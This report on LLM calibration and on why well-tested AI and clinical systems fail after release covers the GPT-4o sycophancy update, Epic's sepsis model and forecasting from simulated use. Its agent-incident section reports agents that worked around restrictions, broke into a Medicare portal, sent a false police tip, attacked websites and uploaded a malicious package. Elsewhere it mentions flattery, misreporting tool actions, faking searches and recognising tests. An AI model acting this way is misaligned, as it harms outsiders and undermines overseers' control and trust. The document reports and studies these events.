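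Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on six newer open models, using token probabilities on MMLU. They tested each post-trained model with and without its chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The "base" model has only learned to predict text.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no chat format | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
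|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. The small Gemma model got 42% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 42%, about what it would have if it were almost certain of every answer. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, except that the base Gemma 27B was worse calibrated than the base 4B. Post-training also worsened calibration in all six models when confidence was measured with P(True), percentages or phrases.

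On average, post-training and the chat format together added 15.8 points to the calibration error, but the chat format accounted for only 2.7 of those points. The researchers traced part of the chat format's effect to what they call ownership bias. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as the user's, and measured its confidence each time. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases.

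This suggests an easy fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure. It reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence would have looked helpful. In ordinary use the model would judge the answer it had chosen, which is right more often, so the benefit might be smaller.

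Base models aren't always well calibrated either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested, including some with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. They became miscalibrated when they first reasoned step by step about mathematics. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that base Qwen3 models were overconfident on decision tasks that involved reasoning. The contrast between calibrated base models and overconfident chat models is therefore most reliable for short, direct answers.

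### Why confidence rises

An example shows how training can do this. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, and the right answer is A in 70% of cases and B in the rest. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, in effect maximises the first expression below. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer maximises the second.

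$$0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p) \qquad\qquad 0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)$$

The first is highest at *p* = 0.7, the calibrated value. The second keeps rising until *p* = 1, because always picking the more likely answer earns the most points on average. Human preferences can have a similar effect. According to research that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, the reward models that stand in for human judges often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

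In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version layer by layer, converting the signals at each layer into a provisional answer. When both versions reached the same final answer, their provisional answers developed similarly, but the post-trained version finished with more confidence. The researchers call this confidence drift. When the final answers differed, the two versions agreed in the early layers and then split sharply at a later one. The researchers call this process drift.

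The distinction matters for repairs that use the base model as a guide. In confidence drift, the base model offers a sensible level of confidence in the same answer. In process drift, its confidence belongs to a different answer, and copying it can make the post-trained model underconfident. The researchers' method, Dual-Align, therefore fits a temperature by minimising a weighted sum:

$$(1-\Delta)\,L_{\text{confidence}} + \Delta\,L_{\text{process}}$$

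Here Δ measures how sharply the two versions diverge on a question. The first loss compares their final probabilities. The second compares how evenly each version spreads support for the answer across the layers after they diverge. The method needs questions and access to both versions, but not the correct answers.

On MMLU, Dual-Align lowered the post-trained model's ECE from 10.8% to 2.9%. Using the first loss alone lowered it only to 10.3%, so most of the improvement depended on the treatment of disagreements. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on questions with known answers, lowered ECE to 1.5%, so a developer who has such answers doesn't need the more elaborate method. The layer comparison locates where the two versions diverge but doesn't identify which part of post-training caused the divergence.

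That limitation applies to all these before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts attack GPT-4 and turned some of their findings into training data, for example to make the model refuse to explain how to synthesise dangerous chemicals. But post-training also used human ratings, additional safety prompts and automated graders that rewarded refusals in the desired style, and any of these could have caused the loss of calibration. Post-training of the open models also combined many changes, so the table above can't show whether red-teaming made calibration better or worse.

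### Stated confidence under adversarial inputs

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether they could lower a model's stated confidence by changing a question without altering its meaning. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, using three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence.

One kind of wording change lowered stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of about 18 points on those questions. It also changed 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones. Across the study, average confidence fell by up to 30%. Most of the existing defences tested were ineffective or made matters worse.

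For users who rely on stated confidence, it is more worrying when the answer switches but the confidence stays the same. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about medical questions, the same kind of change lowered its average confidence only from 96.6% to 94.8%, but 24% of its right answers became wrong. Wrong answers that switched were not necessarily corrected. A doctor who reviewed only low-confidence answers would probably miss many of the new mistakes.

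Steady confidence can therefore be misleading. On one set of reasoning questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell only from 96.3% to 95.6% under another attack when it had to give just an answer and a percentage. When it had to give a confidence figure at each step, the average fell from 85.2% to 71.1%. An average so close to 100% leaves little room to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, so the smaller drop may not mean the first prompt is more robust.

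These attacks aimed to lower confidence, which could improve the calibration of an overconfident model, so they are better evidence that stated confidence is unstable than that attacks worsen calibration. The researchers checked their results on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but all four models are more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score for confidence that stays high while answers change. It subtracts the model's uncertainty from the amount its predictions change under small rewordings:

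$$\mathrm{SUA}(x) = S(x) - \lambda\,H(x)$$

*S* is the average change in the predicted probabilities, *H* is their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and λ sets the balance between the two. A high score flags questions on which the model's predictions are unstable but confident. The paper also claims that a low score limits the model's worst-case error, but this doesn't follow, because the proof replaces the largest change with the average change, which can be much smaller. The score may still be a useful warning.

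### Training for calibration directly

A developer can also reward a model for accurate confidence, as three recent methods do. The table gives one result for each method, comparing the model with and without it on questions from outside the training data.

| Method and model | Training questions | Test questions | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B model | Mathematics | GPQA, difficult science | 41.9% → 9.3% | 35.7% → 38.2% |
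| EUA-Cal, Llama 3 8B | Easy school science | Common sense | 25.4% → 12.5% | 72.1% → 73.1% |
| CALM, Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | Mixed multiple choice | 17.8% → 10.5% | 66.8% → 64.5% |

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, asks the model for a percentage before and after it reasons. Leaving out a reward for using the right format, each attempt earns:

$$c + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\hat{p})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\bigr]$$

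Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were right. The squared penalty is lowest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if it reports 40% after each answer and 0.49 if it reports 90%.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy from the same starting point with a reward for right answers only. Its ECE on GPQA rose from 41.9% to 60.9%. It was right 38.6% of the time, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. Comparing the two copies gives much cleaner evidence than comparing base and chat models, because the copies differed mainly in whether the reward depended on confidence.

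However, CALIBER did not make the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were right on GPQA, where the AUC was 0.584 before and 0.585 after. The model had learned to be less confident about difficult science in general, which helps a user decide how far to trust it on the subject but not which answers to check. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUC did rise, from 0.76 to 0.81. On SimpleQA, where the model answered only 5% of questions correctly, the ECE fell from 72.0% to 29.6%, but the model was still far too confident.

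Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observe that calibration is often best early in fine-tuning, and that further training adds little accuracy but a lot of confidence. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves an early copy of the model and restarts training with a penalty for moving away from that copy's predictions. A second penalty uses the copy's internal representation of each example to preserve some uncertainty on examples near the boundary between two answers. The figures in the table compare EUA-Cal with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. On a harder set of school science questions, ECE fell from 18.3% to 9.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 79.8% to 77.6%.

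CALM, from Jin and colleagues, adjusts the training loss to spread the model's probabilities more evenly, while requiring the model to stay good at its training task. This suits an overconfident model but could harm an underconfident one. The Llama result came with a drop in average accuracy on five standard language tests, from 72.8% to 67.0%. The calibration results for this model also varied considerably between training runs.

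In the same study, the effect of temperature scaling depended heavily on the calibration data. Fitting the temperature on other material raised the Llama model's ECE on the multiple-choice questions from 17.8% to 25.1%, while fitting it on questions of the same kind lowered ECE to 2.2%. CALM reached 17.5% after training on such questions. It is therefore of most interest to developers who can't collect labelled examples from the conditions of use.

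None of these methods trains on red-team attacks. They show that better calibration can carry over to unfamiliar questions when developers train for it, but they don't show that stress-testing improves calibration as a side effect.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

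$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

No probability appears in this formula, so the rate can't be a calibration error. It also leaves out the right answers, which can make a reliable model look careless. Here are two imaginary models, each asked 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
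| First | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 17% |

Suppose both models report 94% confidence whenever they answer. The first guesses at three times the rate of the second, yet it is almost perfectly calibrated on the answers it gives, while the second is overconfident by about 11 points.

The rate partly reflects how willing a model is to answer when unsure, which depends on what its developer rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and others that most benchmarks encourage guessing because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model would maximise its score by answering every question. If one point were deducted for a wrong answer, the same model should answer only when its confidence was above 50%, so it would guess less often with no change in its probabilities.

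### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured the calibration of the same language model with and without red-team training. The closest evidence is Li and Michael's comparison on natural language inference, where models trained only on adversarial examples were more overconfident. Those models were much smaller than today's chat models, and their training data came from people trying to fool a classifier rather than make a chat model break its rules.

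The reward used in most red-team training gives little reason to expect better calibration. In OpenAI's self-play, for example, the defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task, regardless of any confidence it reports. The CALIBER control shows that calibration can get much worse when the reward ignores confidence, but that control was trained on mathematics, and training against attackers may have a different effect.

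OpenAI already has two suitable models, the versions of GPT-5-Mini from its IH-Challenge experiment. It could measure the confidence of both on familiar questions, unfamiliar questions and questions altered by an attacker, using at least two of the methods above. It would also need a third version with the same amount of extra training, but on ordinary material.

The researchers would have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and is right on 72 of the 80 straightforward ones but only 8 of the 20 tricky ones. Its accuracy is 80%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. If red-team training only taught it to refuse the tricky questions, it would be right on 90% of the rest and appear perfectly calibrated, even though its stated confidence had not changed. A fair comparison would include the ECE on the questions that all the versions answered,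 along with each version's refusal rate.

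## Systems that passed testing and failed in use

After release, people use a system in conditions that no tester planned for, and some well-tested systems have failed publicly in those conditions. A failure can reach users because nobody looked for it, because the tests measured the wrong thing, or because the developer saw a warning and released the system anyway.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

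In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists the checks the update had passed. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the good results with users.

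The A/B test also had the same weakness as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to please users would do well however many people took part. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes one by one, and each looked beneficial, but it suspects that together they caused the problem.

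OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said that it would let behavioural problems block a release.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical-records software to hospitals. One of its models scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

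*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model already in wide use on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

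Epic had tested the model, but against a poor definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by recognising what doctors already suspect, so more testing of the same kind would have given the same good result. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

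In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients in four health systems, all of which had retrained the new one. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its results were close to Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of local retraining from that of the new design. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

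The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom Epic says the scores are unreliable. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there.

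Doctors in these hospitals saw the alerts, which could have led them to order more of the tests that define sepsis and so made the model look more accurate. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the new version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They measured calibration as well:

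| Definition of sepsis | Patients with sepsis | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 5% |
| Public health surveillance (ASE) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% |
| Hospital quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% |

The model ranked patients best under the definition for which it was worst calibrated. If its scores were too high throughout, the share of patients with sepsis and the ECE add up to its average score, about 8% under all three definitions. The model would then have overstated the average risk by a factor of about three to seven. Epic's scores aren't meant as probabilities, but a doctor who reads a score of 60 as a 60% risk will be misled.

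The old problem also partly remains. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign of suspected sepsis, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In a similar check, Wong, Currey and colleagues found a drop of at most 0.03.

### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of AI agents doing things nobody had asked for. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. By mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that one agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government didn't hear of it until September.

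Before an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026). GPT-5.6's tendency to exceed users' intentions in coding evaluations was another warning sign. At least some of the problem was therefore visible in a milder form, though public accounts rarely include which tests a particular agent had passed.

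Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

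Some of these actions happened during testing, so not all of them show a model passing its tests and then failing in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) covers a review of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that activity in two outside partners' evaluations also went beyond the intended limits.

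The people who set up these tests had failed to contain them. The Claude models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products and had been told that their targets weren't real. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about how a released model would treat a website it knows to be real. Working around a restriction is more worrying, because the model continued after it had run into a limit.

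Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as tests.

### Epic's estimates and outside measurements

Comparing developers' estimates with what happens after release across many models or behaviours gives better evidence than a few conspicuous failures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Epic's prediction tools, using 22 outside studies of more than 2.3 million patients.

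| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

Epic's estimate was too high every time, by between 0.01 and about 0.15, so the sepsis model was one of the worst cases rather than a typical one. Some of the gaps also reflect which patients were studied. Two of the three studies behind the 0.76 covered only people with cancer, whose risks are harder to tell apart because so many are gravely ill. The third study covered more than 200,000 older adults and found 0.82.

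Average performance also doesn't reliably predict performance at any one hospital. Across nine hospitals in a single network, the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The review couldn't compare the calibration of Epic's tools because most of the studies didn't report it.

### Forecasts for chatbots from real conversations

For language models, the best comparison comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a new model responds to users' past conversations. After release, the researchers ran the same automated graders on real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI later used the method on GPT-5.6.

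They compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual adversarial tests, which use real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common. A large change is an increase or decrease by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Method | All 27 changes | 13 large changes | Large changes, leaving out extremism |
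|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated use | 20 | 12 | 9 of 10 |
| Adversarial prompts | 16 | 7 | 7 of 10 |

Extremist content accounts for much of the difference. Every model passed all the adversarial prompts about it, so those prompts could not predict changes in its rate in use, which rose, fell and rose again. The adversarial prompts predicted the other large changes reasonably well.

They did worse on the size of an improvement. In ten of the 27 comparisons, the new model failed fewer adversarial prompts than the old one. In all ten, the rate in real use fell by a smaller proportion or rose. The median improvement was about 51% on the prompts and 17% in use. Four examples:

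| Prohibited content | Models | Adversarial prompts failed | Bad answers per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Harassment | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 29.4% → 19.0% | 70.4 → 56.0 |
| Help with violent crime | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |

Some of this gap comes from selecting lucky scores, and some from using prompts on which earlier models had failed. When scores on the prompts got worse, they did not consistently exaggerate the change. But a developer who took the fall from 7.7% to zero to mean that the problem was gone would have been wrong.

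Simulated use also gives a direct estimate of how often a failure will happen. Most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
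| Stating facts that its own reasoning doubts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast of a threefold rise in false reports about tools was almost exactly right. The worst miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The rate was forecast to fall sixfold, but it tripled. The behavior in the second row is the one in the study most closely related to calibration, and it did not rise as forecast.

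Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, they were closer for eight. The method is therefore most useful when rates change a lot, which a developer can't know in advance. The researchers improved their simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. The forecasts they had registered before release didn't clearly beat either the adversarial tests or the assumption of no change.

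Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so better engineering could help. Realistic conversations also reduced evaluation awareness. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in standard evaluations.

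The method depends on graders that read the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer Astra model much less revealing about misbehaviour. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Outsiders can try the same thing with public data in place of a company's private records, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The typical estimate was off by a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

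### What a list of failures leaves out

None of the cases above can be compared with the same system released without testing. Nobody knows how the GPT-4o update would have behaved if OpenAI had skipped its safety tests, or how many worse versions OpenAI had already rejected because of them. Developers have little reason to announce that nothing went wrong, and a failure that testers fix before release may never become public.

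The systems that developers test most are also the ones people use and watch most. Suppose a heavily tested chatbot has a billion conversations a week and fails badly in one of every 10 million, while an untested chatbot has a million conversations a week and fails badly in one of every 100,000. The tested chatbot would fail badly 100 times a week and the untested one 10 times. A list of incidents would make the tested chatbot look ten times worse, although its failure rate per conversation is 100 times lower.

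Uneven disclosure also distorts the lists. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, catalogues 44 cases. Of the 24 taken from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its agents misbehave. METR also notes that many public descriptions contain too little information to interpret easily.

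Given these gaps, testing may prevent many failures that nobody sees, and the public cases may be the few it missed. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's red-teamers caught GPT-4o imitating users' voices, and others found the "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E's filters, both in time for the company to act. But examples of problems caught in testing are as selective as examples of problems missed, and they don't show how often the problems would have occurred in use or how well the fixes worked there.

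### Measuring the failures that testing prevented

OpenAI's simulation method could provide the missing comparison with an unrepaired model. A developer would save a copy of the model just before a repair, then have both versions respond to the same real conversations. If the copy gave 60 bad answers per 100,000 and the repaired model gave 20, the repair would be preventing 40 per 100,000. No user would have to talk to the unrepaired model, and flaws in the simulation would partly cancel out because they affect both versions. The comparison would again need a control model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary material.

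The developer would separately count failures that the testers had found and failures that nobody had tested for. If stress-testing prevents hidden failures, those the testers found should become less common in real conversations as well as on adversarial prompts. Untested failures should also become less common if the benefits transfer. Recording the models' confidence in the same answers would test calibration with little extra work.

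For failures that do little harm, a developer could also assign users at random to the old and new versions. OpenAI did this in its A/B test of the GPT-4o update, and if it had also measured sycophancy, it might have found the problem while few people were affected.

To check any of this, outsiders would need records of which failures the testers found, what the developer changed, how many candidates it rejected, and how much people used the released version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators. OpenAI says the field has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use, and says it is working on a voluntary one. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the ones OpenAI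 disclosed, and argued for extending them.
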